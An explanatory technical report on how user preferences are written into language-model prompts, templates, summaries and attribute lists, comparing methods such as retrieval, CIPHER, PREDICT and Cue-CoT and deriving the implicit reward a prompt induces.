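# Encoding user preferences in prompts and templates: how it works, where it fails, and how it compares with explicit attributes

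## What does it mean to put a preference into a prompt?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and their users want different kinds of answers, from two sentences to two pages. The easiest way to adapt a model to one person is to write that person's wish, or a record of their past choices, into the prompt, which is the text the model receives before it answers. This doesn't require training the model or having access to its internals.

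Yu, Xing and Xue (2026), in *EXACT*, grant that curated prompts and instruction templates are simple to deploy, but object that they rely on "heuristic prompt design" and offer "limited interpretability" of the preferences behind them. In other words, people find the wording by trial and error, and the finished prompt does not show which preferences the model acts on or how strongly. Both objections may be right, but Yu and colleagues assert them more than they argue for them. They make both in half a sentence, cite two papers from 2023 as examples of the practice, and then propose a competing method of their own that describes each user by named attributes such as formal or concise.

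### Text in, probabilities out

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response, as Lambert (2025) sets out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is the product of these step-by-step probabilities. With x for the prompt, y for a response of T tokens and π for the model:

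$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A model therefore spreads probability over every possible answer to a question, and adapting it to a person means moving some of that probability towards answers the person would like. One can do this by changing π, x, or how the software picks a response from the distribution.

Fine-tuning changes π. Developers take a model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on selected examples, which alters its weights, the internal numbers that determine its probabilities. Putting a preference in a prompt requires no further training, but it relies on fine-tuning done earlier. Lambert gives the example of a model that has had only its first training. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with the same question about Germany, because lists of questions are common in text. It reliably replies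 that the capital is Paris only after fine-tuning on instructions and answers. An instruction to be brief works on a chat model because the model has already had this kind of fine-tuning.

Prompting means changing x, the model's input. In *The Prompt Report*, a survey of prompting techniques, Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues (2024) define a prompt as an input that guides a model's output, and they complain that the field's terminology is muddled. In an influential early paper, a model was given the text "Translate English to French: llama", but only the word "llama" was called the prompt. The whole string would now be called the prompt, and this report uses the term that way.

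That string often includes a system prompt, which comes from a developer or the user's settings and applies to the whole conversation. Lambert's example is an instruction to answer every question in the style of a pirate. The software joins the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies into one sequence of tokens, with special markers between them, so a preference in the system prompt reaches the model as part of the same text and not through a separate channel.

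A template is a fixed prompt text with slots. "Write a poem about the following topic", followed by a slot for the topic, becomes a prompt once somebody fills the slot. (Programmers also speak of a "chat template", meaning the code that places the markers between messages. That is a different thing.)

Decoding is the step-by-step choice of tokens from the model's probabilities. The software usually draws them partly at random. Yu and colleagues, for instance, use a temperature of 0.7, which sharpens the distribution in favour of likely tokens, and a "top-p" of 0.95, which limits each draw to the smallest group of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. Two runs of the same prompt can therefore give different answers, and a preference in the prompt changes how likely each answer is without guaranteeing any of them. Yu and colleagues count prompting among decoding-time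 methods, which change the output while the model generates it and leave the main model's weights alone.

### One user and one choice

Ruth, an invented user, wants short, formal answers. She asks when to repot a fern and gets two responses. One says, "Repot the fern in early spring, once its roots fill the pot." The other opens with "Great question!" and gives the same advice in a hundred chatty words. Ruth picks the first. Her request, the two responses and her choice make up a preference pair.

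Pairs are the standard raw material for learning what people like, since choosing between two answers is easier than scoring one. To get from choices to something a computer can optimise, researchers mostly use a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength and sets the probability that item i beats item j at i's share of their combined strength, $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, where r is a score, or reward, that can take any value, turns this into

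$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))}}$$

where $y_w$ is the response the user preferred and $y_l$ the one she passed over. If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. A gap of 1 makes it about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88%, a gap of 3 about 95%. Only the gap counts: adding ten to both rewards changes nothing, so a reward of 5 means nothing until one knows what the alternative scored. To fit rewards to data, researchers look for the ones that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This amounts to logistic regression on reward differences.

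The formula is convenient but easy to overinterpret. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the Bradley–Terry model as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process, and the reward as standing for whatever aspects of a response the judge happened to be using. Ruth, for example, may have picked the short answer because of its length, because of its tone, or because she dislikes being told that her question is great. One pair cannot separate these reasons, and even a hundred pairs cannot separate length from tone if the short answers are always the formal ones too.

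### Four ways to write Ruth down

Ruth can write what she wants in the prompt, such as "Answer briefly and in a formal tone." If she puts this sentence in the system prompt, it applies to every later request. A developer with many users would more likely keep a template, such as "Answer in a ___ tone, in at most ___ sentences", and fill in the blanks for each user. Schulhoff and colleagues call instructions like these style instructions.

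The developer can also use history injection, which means pasting Ruth's past choices into the prompt. These would be the fern question and a few dozen like it, each with both responses and a note of which one she chose. Nobody states the preference, so the model has to produce a response that fits the pattern in her choices. Researchers call the ability behind this in-context learning, because the prompt changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights. Schulhoff and colleagues warn that "learning" may be the wrong word, since the examples may only specify which of the model's many existing behaviours to use. A model that saw plenty of terse, formal prose in training, for example, probably doesn't need Ruth's examples to learn that style.

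A third record of Ruth's preferences consists of two words, Formal and Concise. Yu and colleagues choose such words from a fixed vocabulary of 42, which also includes Myopic, Hedonist and Conspiracy. The record doesn't show how much each property matters.

Numbers can supply that. Ruth might be concise 0.8 and formal 0.6, with everything else near zero. Her figures are made up, but *Drift* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives real ones for a participant in PRISM, a dataset in which people chose between model responses. This person used language models only for language learning, and their choices produced scores of 1.46 for concise and −1.19 for old-fashioned. The minus sign records an aversion, which a bare list of wanted attributes can't include. *Drift* uses the weights to scale adjustments to the probabilities of the next token, rather than writing them into a prompt.

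### What "implicit" means, and to whom

Authors rely heavily on the words "implicit" and "explicit" when they discuss these four forms, but they use the words in conflicting ways, with at least three different meanings.

Often the user never stated the preference that goes into a prompt. The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls a preference explicit if the user specifies it directly and implicit if a system has to infer it from behaviour or context. For testing, researchers also create implicit preferences from explicit ones. A template in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) instructs a model to turn a stated preference into a dialogue of about five turns that conveys it, at the right strength and scope, without the user announcing it. In such a dialogue, Ruth might mention that she had skipped to the last line of yesterday's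 reply.

Whether a user states a preference or only hints at it affects how well models follow it. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) tested preferences expressed in four ways: a direct statement, a mention buried in other material, hints in the user's style, and hints in remarks about past experiences. Models followed the hints less well than the statements. The drop was steepest for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, possibly because the other models made little use of the preferences however the user expressed them. When models infer preferences from hints, they can also rely on stereotypes. Across the models tested in *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), accuracy on unstated preferences was 48.9% when the preference fitted a common stereotype and 33.0% when it contradicted one.

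Stated preferences are not necessarily the better guide. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo predict PRISM participants' choices from what the participants had written about themselves and about how they wanted a language model to behave. It was right about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They take this as a hint that people's descriptions of their own taste miss much of it, though they concede that their analysis is not thorough. The descriptions may simply have been too general to predict a choice between two particular answers.

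In the second sense, a preference is implicit if no variable represents it, meaning that no separate item in the system states the preference and its strength, regardless of what the user said. Yu and colleagues use this sense when they write that prompts encode preferences implicitly, and their criticism depends on it. By this standard, even the preference in Ruth's blunt sentence is implicit. Xu and colleagues instead list natural-language prompts among the ways to represent explicit preferences, next to vectors of rewards. The two groups agree on the facts, but Xu and colleagues classify a preference by where it came from, while Yu and colleagues classify it by how the system stores it.

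A preference written into a prompt is easy to read, but its effect can be known only by running the model. An instruction to answer "briefly" might produce forty words or a hundred and forty.

| Ruth's preference as | Did she say it? | Does a variable represent it? | Is the effect known before a run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a written instruction | yes | no | no |
| past choices in the prompt | no | no | no |
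| a list of attributes | either way | yes, without strength | no |
| numerical attribute values | either way | yes, with strength | no |

The last column is the same in every row. Nobody can tell how long Ruth's next answer will be from either the figure 0.8 or the word "briefly".

Kim and colleagues use the phrase "implicit user preferences" in their title, but their method represents each user by explicit attribute weights, and Yu and colleagues describe it that way. As the table also shows, both descriptions are correct, because the users only made choices and the method turns those choices into named quantities.

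### Attributes inside prompts

Methods that use explicit attributes can also rely on prompts. Yu and colleagues put their attributes in the prompt, as an extra line after the user's request, such as "Attributes: Direct, Concise, Analytic." Kim and colleagues steer with numbers, but they define each attribute with a system prompt. For example, they define the formal attribute with "You are an AI assistant with a formal tone." Someone had to choose that wording from many similar options, and they acknowledge that changing the basic template may shift performance a little. The complaint about trial and error can therefore apply to attribute methods too.

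A prompt template can also use explicit attributes. A slot for tone is a variable, so a developer who stores "formal" as Ruth's preference and fills the slot with it is conditioning on an attribute, even if the developer doesn't call it one.

Suppose Ruth herself types "Attributes: Formal, Concise" under her question about ferns. If an attribute method picks the same two words and adds them in the same place, the same model receives the same text and assigns the same probability to every possible response. The method also stores an entry for Ruth outside the model, separate from any particular prompt, that somebody can look up and change one word at a time.

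## How do prompts and templates carry a user's preferences?

Developers rarely start with a tidy label such as "Formal, Concise". They have whatever a user has typed, chosen or corrected, and they must turn it into text. Richardson, Kar and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating Summarization and Retrieval for Enhanced Personalization via Large Language Models*, state the goal as learning $p(y \mid x, u)$, the probability of a response y given a request x and a user u. A language model takes only text, so the software has to put text about the user where u should be:

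$$\bar{x} = \phi(x, t_u)$$

Here $t_u$ is the text about the user, φ is the template that combines it with the request, and $\bar{x}$ is the finished prompt. Information about the user can be lost when the software produces $t_u$ and again when the model interprets it.

| Form | What goes in | Text in the prompt | What the model must work out | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction or persona | a wish or a description | the same words | what they mean for this request | anything the user didn't think to mention |
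| Worked examples | a few past texts or choices | the examples | which of their features the user cares about | habits those examples don't show |
| Full history | every past record | all of it | which records matter | little, but the model may overlook much of a long prompt |
| Retrieved history | records that resemble the request | a few records | the same as for examples | habits visible only in other records |
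| Summary | a long history | a paragraph or a line | how a general description applies here | exact wording and rare habits |
| Inferred preference | edits or writing samples | a phrase or a list | how to carry it out | whatever the inference got wrong |

### Instructions, personas and survey answers

Ruth's written instruction leaves the model to infer only how brief to be. A persona, which describes a character for the model or the person it is addressing, leaves it more to infer. *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a system message that makes the model "an adept Python mentor" whose audience knows basic programming. The model has to infer from this how much of its code to explain.

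Facts about a person are even further from a preference. *ReLay* (2026), a study of plain-language summaries that models tailor to individual readers, uses a template that inserts a participant's unprocessed survey answers. These cover demographics, health, use of AI and familiarity with the topic, but not how the summary should be written. The model has to infer a style from facts such as the reader's age or health, so stereotypes can come in here too.

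Models don't always act on clear instructions. In early experiments, Lee and colleagues found that open models, unlike commercial ones, couldn't adapt to preferences in a system message. They suspected the training data, in which the system message was typically a generic line such as "You are a helpful assistant". A model trained mostly on such lines has little chance to learn that the content of the system message matters.

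Their remedy was more varied training data. They took about 66,000 user requests and had GPT-4 Turbo write three sets of preferences for each one, covering style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo then turned each set into a system message and wrote an answer to match, which gave about 197,000 system messages. Because the same request appears with three different messages and answers, a model can predict the right answer only by using the message.

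Lee and colleagues trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, on this data and called the result Janus. They tested it on 921 unseen combinations of request and system message. Human judges rated its answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 66.4% of comparisons. Against the standard chat version of Mistral 7B, the figure was 75.2%.

It's less clear how much of this comes from heeding the message. On a five-point scale, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, a version of Janus trained on generally helpful answers without system messages scored 3.88. Training on the tailored answers, still without the messages, raised the score to 4.01, and adding the messages raised it to 4.17. So nearly half of the gain came from better or more varied answers alone. Also, when Lee and colleagues withheld the system message at test time, Janus's score fell only slightly. They present this as a sign of robustness.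 But a score that measures fit to a particular preference ought to fall a lot when the model never receives that preference, so the test probably rewards general quality too. (The standard Mistral model did lose a lot without the message.)

### Examples, histories and retrieval

With worked examples, users don't have to describe their taste. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, test a template that shows the model several of its earlier summaries, each followed by the user's corrected version, and then asks it to summarize a new article in light of those edits. Edits are as ambiguous as choices. If Ruth cut a sentence about clay pots, she may dislike long answers or own only plastic pots.

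The simplest form of history injection puts the user's whole history in the prompt, without selecting from it. However, the user pays for every token of the history on every request, and Richardson and colleagues point out that models tend to do worse with long inputs. They could not use this method because their answering model accepted only 512 tokens. Current models accept far more, and *VIBE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for personalised models, includes full-history prompting to test whether a long history helps. Its other prompting baselines add either a summary of past dialogues or a few retrieved snippets.

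In retrieval, software searches the user's history for the records most like the new request and pastes the top few into the prompt. *VIBE-Bench* does this with BM25, an older search formula that scores word overlap, and with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings. If Ruth asks about pruning roses, both would probably find her fern question but miss the complaint letter from which she deleted every exclamation mark, though that letter may be the best evidence about her tone.

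Similarity of subject is a poor measure of how much a record reveals about the user. *Less Is Personal* (2026) proposes separating the two by replacing a record from the user's history with an equally relevant one from someone else's, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. If the output is just as good, the user's record was supplying subject matter and nothing specific to the user. The method also counts the tokens each record uses and allows for the possibility that including no history is best.

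### Summaries

Richardson and colleagues wrote one of the two 2023 papers that Yu and colleagues cite as examples of curated prompts and templates. They worry that retrieval misses the larger picture of a user, and their answer is to add a summary. In outline, they use two templates. The first runs once per user, in advance:

> {the researcher's past papers} Summarise this person's research interests.

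The second runs with every request:

> {request} {the most similar past papers} {the stored summary}

A large, slow model can write the summary beforehand, so the user doesn't have to wait for it. The wording of the first template depends on the task. For product reviews, the model must give only the user's most common positive and negative scores, in a fixed format. For tweets, it must describe the person's style, including punctuation and capitalisation.

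Richardson and colleagues tested on LaMP, a benchmark in which a model predicts what a particular person wrote or chose. They used six of its seven tasks, since the seventh relies on private data. The scores in the table below are accuracy for the first two tasks, average error for ratings (lower is better), and ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with the person's real text, for the last three. Vicuna, a smaller model than GPT-3.5, wrote the summaries for news categories and ratings, and GPT-3.5 wrote the rest.

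| Task | No user data | 1 retrieved record | 4 retrieved records | Summary only | Summary + 1 record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which paper did the author cite? | 0.516 | 0.650 | 0.709 | 0.738 | 0.743 |
| News category | 0.731 | 0.782 | 0.807 | 0.801 | 0.814 |
| Product rating (error) | 0.311 | 0.284 | 0.280 | 0.305 | 0.277 |
| News headlines | 0.152 | 0.177 | 0.188 | 0.170 | 0.181 |
| Paper titles | 0.424 | 0.447 | 0.448 | 0.424 | 0.448 |
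| Tweets | 0.510 | 0.502 | 0.513 | 0.510 | 0.512 |

A summary plus one record beat four records on the first two tasks and roughly matched them on three more, but did worse on headlines. Richardson and colleagues correctly describe this as equal or better performance on most tasks with 75% less retrieved data, but the prompt was not necessarily shorter. They cut the records from four to one to make room for the summary within 512 tokens.

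Some of the ties are also easy to achieve. On tweets, a model with no information about the user scored 0.510, so there was almost nothing to gain. The paper-title task is more informative. One past paper raised the score by 0.023, while a summary alone did not raise it, so the past paper supplied something useful that the summary left out. On the citation task, the summary took the model from little better than guessing to 74%. Summaries seem to have conveyed people's topics much better than their writing style.

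Richardson and colleagues fine-tuned their answering model on the finished prompts, although Yu and colleagues list the work among methods that leave the model's weights unchanged. Richardson and colleagues' scores therefore don't show how an unmodified model would perform with the same prompts.

Recent templates require fuller descriptions of the user. The *MIRROR* (2026) template requires a report on a user's preferences in content, organisation, tone, terminology, sentence structure and level of detail. It also forbids quoting whole sentences from the history, which removes the most direct evidence of style. In *PRISM-X* (2026), GPT-4o writes a portrait from a person's demographics, their own account of what they want, and the responses they chose and rejected. One portrait begins with a "mature male" who values collaborative principles. The same paragraph can therefore mix guesses based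 on a few choices with things the person said outright.

A history may be too long to summarise in one go. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) describes two existing solutions. One is to summarise the history in batches and then summarise the summaries. The other is to keep a running summary and revise it with each new record. In a running summary, the oldest records go through the most rewrites, so a habit that Ruth showed once, two years ago, could be lost in any of them.

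### Inferring the user's state of mind

Yu and colleagues' other example, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Cue-CoT*, uses no stored history. The model first infers the user's personality, emotions and psychological state from the current conversation, and then answers in the light of them. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the practice of having a model write out intermediate reasoning before its answer. The two-step version uses these templates, again in outline:

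> {conversation} Infer the user's personality, emotions and psychological state.

> {conversation} {the inferred state} Reply to the user.

A one-step version asks the model for the user's inferred state and the reply together. Both versions keep the conversation in the prompt, so no information is lost, but the inferred state may be false. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks whether people can learn the violin and piano from free online lessons, and then whether they can learn them from scratch. The model infers interest in music, a possible lack of confidence, and "some anxiety and worry", and then tells the user not to lose heart.

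Wang and colleagues compared the results with ordinary prompting on six sets of conversations, three Chinese and three English, and had ChatGPT judge which reply was better. When ChatGPT also wrote the replies, the two-step version won 83% to 96% of comparisons on helpfulness. On acceptability, or how likely the user is to accept the reply, it won 56% to 65% in Chinese and 89% to 97% in English. The one-step version was less reliable because weaker models had trouble following its longer instructions. With Alpaca, a small English model, it won only 20% of comparisons on questions from Quora, while the two-step version won 81%.

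These win rates are probably too high, because ChatGPT, the judge, always saw the ordinary reply first, and order mattered. Three master's students judged samples of the same pairs, and ChatGPT agreed with them on 64% to 84% of the two-step comparisons, depending on the dataset and criterion. When Wang and colleagues reversed the order, agreement fell to between 37% and 69%, as expected if ChatGPT favours whichever reply comes second. The acceptability criterion also includes whether a reply considers the user's personality and emotional state, which the method tells the model to consider. Still, the students must mostly have liked the two-step replies too. On the Quora questions, ChatGPT chose them 86% of the time for helpfulness and agreed with the students 82% of the time, so the students must have chosen them in roughly two-thirds of the pairs or more.

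Nobody checked whether the inferred states were right. Wang and colleagues say that the true state is hard to establish and that a wrong inference can still lead to a good reply. Without that check, the experiment supports the two-step template but doesn't show that the model understood anyone. A general instruction to consider the user's feelings might have helped nearly as much.

### Writing down a preference nobody stated

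A user's edits are a cheap source of evidence, since people correct drafts anyway. Gao and colleagues' method, CIPHER, turns the edits into short written preferences in five steps:

1. The user supplies an article to summarise, or notes for an email.
2. The software finds the most similar past inputs, up to five in the main version, and takes the preference stored with each.
3. The language model merges these preferences into one phrase, and the template inserts it: write for a user who prefers the following style.
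4. The user edits the draft.
5. If the edits are more than minimal, the model compares the draft with the edited version, describes the user's preference in a short phrase, and stores it with the input.

The test had 200 rounds for each task. GPT-4 played the user and had a hidden preference for each kind of document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and a question-and-answer format for film reviews. Gao and colleagues counted the tokens that the user inserted, deleted or replaced. Without learning, the total was 48,269 for summaries and 31,103 for emails. CIPHER reduced the summary total to 32,974, and its best version on emails reduced that total to 8,391. When the model received the true preference, the totals were 6,573 for summaries and 1,851 for emails. CIPHER achieved a little over a third of the possible reduction on summaries and over three-quarters on emails.

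Pasting in past edits as examples did worse and used several times as many tokens. It left 38,560 tokens of edits on summaries, and on emails it left about as many as no learning did. Using a single preference for all documents left even more edits on summaries, 65,218 tokens, so a wrong preference can make more work for a user than no preference.

Much of the loss occurs when the model describes a user's edit in words. Gao and colleagues found that the model often missed a preference for brevity or for second-person narrative. Merging preferences made them vaguer, turning "second-person narrative" into plain "narrative". The templates may encourage this because they limit the output to a short phrase and to widely used preferences. Traits also carried over from one document type to another. Late in one run, CIPHER described the user's taste in film reviews as "Concise, Structured Q&A with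 Whimsical Clarity", when the hidden preference was for direct and concise answers.

In the email task, the retrieved emails came from the right kind of document only about 26% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random picks among four equally common kinds. Finding the right precedent therefore can't explain most of the reduction in editing. Perhaps any learned style was closer to what the simulated user wanted than GPT-4's default. But that explanation is incomplete, because CIPHER's preferences matched the right document type 36% to 49% of the time, which should not happen with random precedents.

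Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2024), in *PREDICT*, object to using a user's edits as the test. They found that edit length varies a lot even between texts that follow the same preference, and that it correlates only weakly with how accurate the inferred preference is. Editing a draft also pulls the user's writing towards the draft. In their version, GPT-4o simulates the user and writes its own text instead of editing a draft. A judge model then scores how well the system's text shows each part of the true preference, from −2 for a clear contradiction to +2 for a clear match.

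The PREDICT method adds three steps to CIPHER's approach. The model writes a trial text from its current guess at the user's preferences, compares it with the user's text and revises the guess, up to three times. It splits compound preferences into parts, so that one wrong part doesn't invalidate the rest. It also checks each part against the user's other texts and drops the parts with too little support.

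| What the prompt contains | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No preference | −1.49 | −1.07 |
| CIPHER's description (better of two versions) | −0.58 | −0.04 |
| PREDICT's prompts without its three additions | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| PREDICT's description | 0.78 | 1.10 |
| The user's past texts | 1.07 | 1.11 |
| PREDICT's description and past texts | 1.32 | 1.64 |
| The true preference | 1.68 | 1.84 |

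Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues describe the stripped-down version in the third row as conceptually equivalent to CIPHER, but with different prompts. The new prompts raised the score by more than 0.9 on both tasks, while the three additions together added another 0.4 on summaries and 0.2 on emails. Most of the improvement over CIPHER therefore seems to come from the wording of the templates, which is consistent with Yu and colleagues' criticism of heuristic prompt design.

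Raw examples, which lost to descriptions in Gao and colleagues' test, beat them on summaries here and tied on emails. The two tests used different kinds of examples and different measures of success, so neither result settles which form is better overall. Examples did best on preferences about format, such as writing in the style of a screenplay. A description tends to break such a format into imperfect pieces. For a preference for tweets, for instance, PREDICT would suggest hashtags, emojis and catchy phrases. Descriptions did better on nuanced tone, such as intensely emotional or sharply critical writing. They also used about a tenth as many tokens as examples when the model answered, though working them out took about six times as many tokens as the stripped-down version did.

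Using both gave the best scores. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) reports the same pattern for a later, similar method. Adding past texts to the method's descriptions raised the score from 1.15 to 1.46 on summaries and from 1.55 to 1.67 on emails, but made the preference text about fourteen times as long.

Almost all of this evidence comes from models playing users whose preferences the researchers wrote in advance. In a small check by Gao and colleagues, seven people they knew preferred CIPHER's summaries to those made from examples in 73% of 15 pairs, but they were judging by a preference the researchers had assigned to them. A preference already written as a phrase is probably easier to recover as a phrase than one nobody has put into words, such as whatever makes Ruth cross out a sentence.

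### Settings in deployed assistants

By 2024, ChatGPT had two kinds of settings for user preferences, as Lee and colleagues describe. In custom instructions, users write a standing preference, such as a request for visual aids with every maths problem, and their wording is preserved. With memory, ChatGPT stores details from conversations for later use. This saves users the trouble of writing instructions, but the software has to select which details to keep, and it may apply a remembered preference where it doesn't belong.

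Lee and colleagues would like assistants to fill in the system message from past conversations so that users don't have to specify anything, but their own training method assumes that someone has already written the preference down.

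## What does a preference prompt do to the model's output?

The text m that conveys Ruth's preference to the model may be an instruction, a summary or a few dozen of her old choices. The model gives a response y to a request x with probability π(y | x) without m and π(y | x, m) with it. The whole effect of m is the difference between these two distributions, so even a sensible-looking m does nothing if the probabilities stay the same.

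### The reward implied by a prompt

Yu and colleagues turn this difference into a score, using a formula that researchers first worked out for training. Suppose developers already have a Bradley–Terry reward r(x, y). They want a new model π′ that earns a high reward but stays close to the original π, so they look for the π′ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi'}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi)$$

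The first term is the average reward of the responses that π′ generates, and the second is a penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π′(y | x)/π(y | x)] over those responses. It is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. The positive number β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Without the penalty, the best π′ would give the highest-scoring response every time.

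The best π′ takes each response's original probability, multiplies it by a factor that depends on the reward, and rescales:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Z(x) is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. π* maximizes the objective because the objective equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π′ ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π′, and the second is highest when π′ equals π*, where the divergence is zero.

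Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved this equation for the reward, which let them train models on preference pairs without building a separate model to score responses. Yu and colleagues put the prompted model in the place of the trained one:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x, m)}{\pi(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

This is the prompt's implicit reward. Any shift in probabilities, even one caused by a typo in the prompt, is the best response to some reward, and the formula recovers that reward. Nobody trained the model to maximise it, and the formula doesn't require the model to have that aim.

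Computing Z(x) would mean adding up a term for every possible response, which nobody can do. Fortunately, both responses in a preference pair answer the same request, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and it disappears when one subtracts them:

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \beta \left[ \log \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x, m)}{\pi(y_1 \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x, m)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x)} \right]$$

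The Bradley–Terry model depends only on this gap. Z(x) does not cancel across different requests, so we can't use these rewards to show that a prompt suits Ruth's question about ferns better than her question about tax.

### How strong is "briefly"?

Suppose Ruth's instruction to be brief and formal changes the probabilities of two replies as follows. (The numbers are invented, and real probabilities for whole replies are far smaller, but only the ratios matter.)

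| | Short reply | Long reply |
|---|---|---|
| Probability without the instruction | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Probability with the instruction | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Multiplied by | 4 | 0.5 |

With β = 1, the reward gap is ln 4 − ln 0.5 = ln 8, or about 2.08. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, someone with this reward would prefer the short reply with probability 0.89. With β = 0.1, the gap shrinks to 0.21 and the probability to 0.55, which is close to the 0.5 that would mean no preference.

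Developers choose β in training, but nobody chooses it when Ruth types an instruction, so her prompt gives no basis for choosing a probability of 0.89 over 0.55. The two replies rank in the same order for every β, but the size of the gap between them has to be estimated from other evidence, such as a record of Ruth's choices. If she chose the short reply in three out of four such pairs, β would have to be about 0.53.

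The strength of the preference depends on the model as well as the instruction's wording. On a second model, the same instruction might multiply the two probabilities by only 1.2 and 0.9, which implies a 0.57 chance of preferring the short reply when β = 1. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) makes a similar distinction for personas, between the pattern of behaviour a model shows and the system prompt used to elicit it.

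The implicit reward measures how much the prompt changes the model's output, not how well the output fits the user. If a model already answers tersely, Ruth's instruction may hardly change its output, and the implicit reward will be close to zero even though she gets exactly what she wants. Length also affects the implicit reward, because the log ratio for a response is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens. If a prompt makes each of a hundred tokens just 1% less likely, the probability of the whole response falls by almost two-thirds.

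Yu and colleagues use the reward gap to choose which attributes to put in a user's prompt. The gap can also show which of two responses an existing prompt's wording favours, provided the software reports the model's probabilities.

### The prompt as evidence

The formula doesn't explain why a particular sentence moves the probabilities. The usual explanation is Bayesian. A model trained on text by many kinds of writers has learned to continue text in many ways, including as a terse expert and as a chatty friend. If c stands for one of these kinds of text, the model's prediction is roughly a weighted average:

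$$\pi(y \mid x, m) = \sum_c P(c \mid x, m)\,\pi(y \mid x, c)$$

The weight on each kind of text c depends on how common it was in the training data and how well it fits the prompt. "Answer briefly" is evidence for the terse expert because short answers tended to follow such requests in the training data.

Fine-tuning changes the weights that a prompt acts on. *LLM Persona Unlearning* summarises one view, in which a model first learns a wide range of characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. A prompt has to shift the model from that starting point, so the same sentence can have different effects on two models with different training, as in the invented example.

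Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, made the account precise enough to test. They consider one concept c against everything else, c′, and a prompt with N examples that fit c. The log odds of c are

$$\log \frac{P(c \mid N)}{P(c' \mid N)} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where b is the log odds before any examples, γ is the weight of the evidence, and α makes each further example count for less. Suppose a model starts by giving Ruth's terse style a 1% chance, so that b is about −4.6, and suppose γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Four of her past choices raise the chance to only 7%. Sixteen raise it to 35%, thirty-six to 80% and sixty-four to 97%. A developer who stopped at four examples would conclude that the method doesn't work.

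Bigelow and colleagues asked the model yes/no questions about whether it would say a given statement. The prompt contained up to 128 earlier questions, with answers in the character of, for instance, a narcissist or a moral nihilist. On Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities, on data not used to fit the formula.

That is a very close fit, but the test was narrow. Bigelow and colleagues also varied the strength of activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations. They tested the formula on steering strengths they had left out when fitting it, but with the same characters. The formula also describes averages over many prompts better than single prompts, and it treats each concept as either present or absent. To use it for Ruth, a developer would first have to estimate b, γ and α by running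 the model on her examples. The developer couldn't use it to tell in advance whether "briefly" is stronger evidence than "concisely".

### Prompts that exist but that nobody can write

Some theoretical results seem to imply that the right prompt can make a model produce almost anything. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) treat a model as a weighted mixture of components, which might correspond to different sources of training text. They prove that if a component has any weight, and its text differs enough from the rest, some prompt makes the whole model behave like that component. The prompt length that guarantees this grows only logarithmically with the component's rarity, so each time a component becomes ten times rarer, the prompt needs the same small extension. Wolf and colleagues were concerned with harmful behaviour,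 but the same reasoning would apply to user preferences, such as terse, formal answers.

The theorem's proof constructs a prompt out of text typical of the component. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) are therefore not quite fair when they object, in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, that the theorem only establishes that the prompt exists and doesn't prescribe how to find it. The construction is still of little use to Ruth. She would need a supply of text that already fits her taste, which amounts to history injection, and she still wouldn't know which one-line instruction has the same effect. Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract a component from a real model either, so in their experiments they fine-tuned a second model to show the behaviour and took text from that. This workaround doesn't help Ruth, because anyone who can fine-tune a model to her taste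 no longer needs the prompt.

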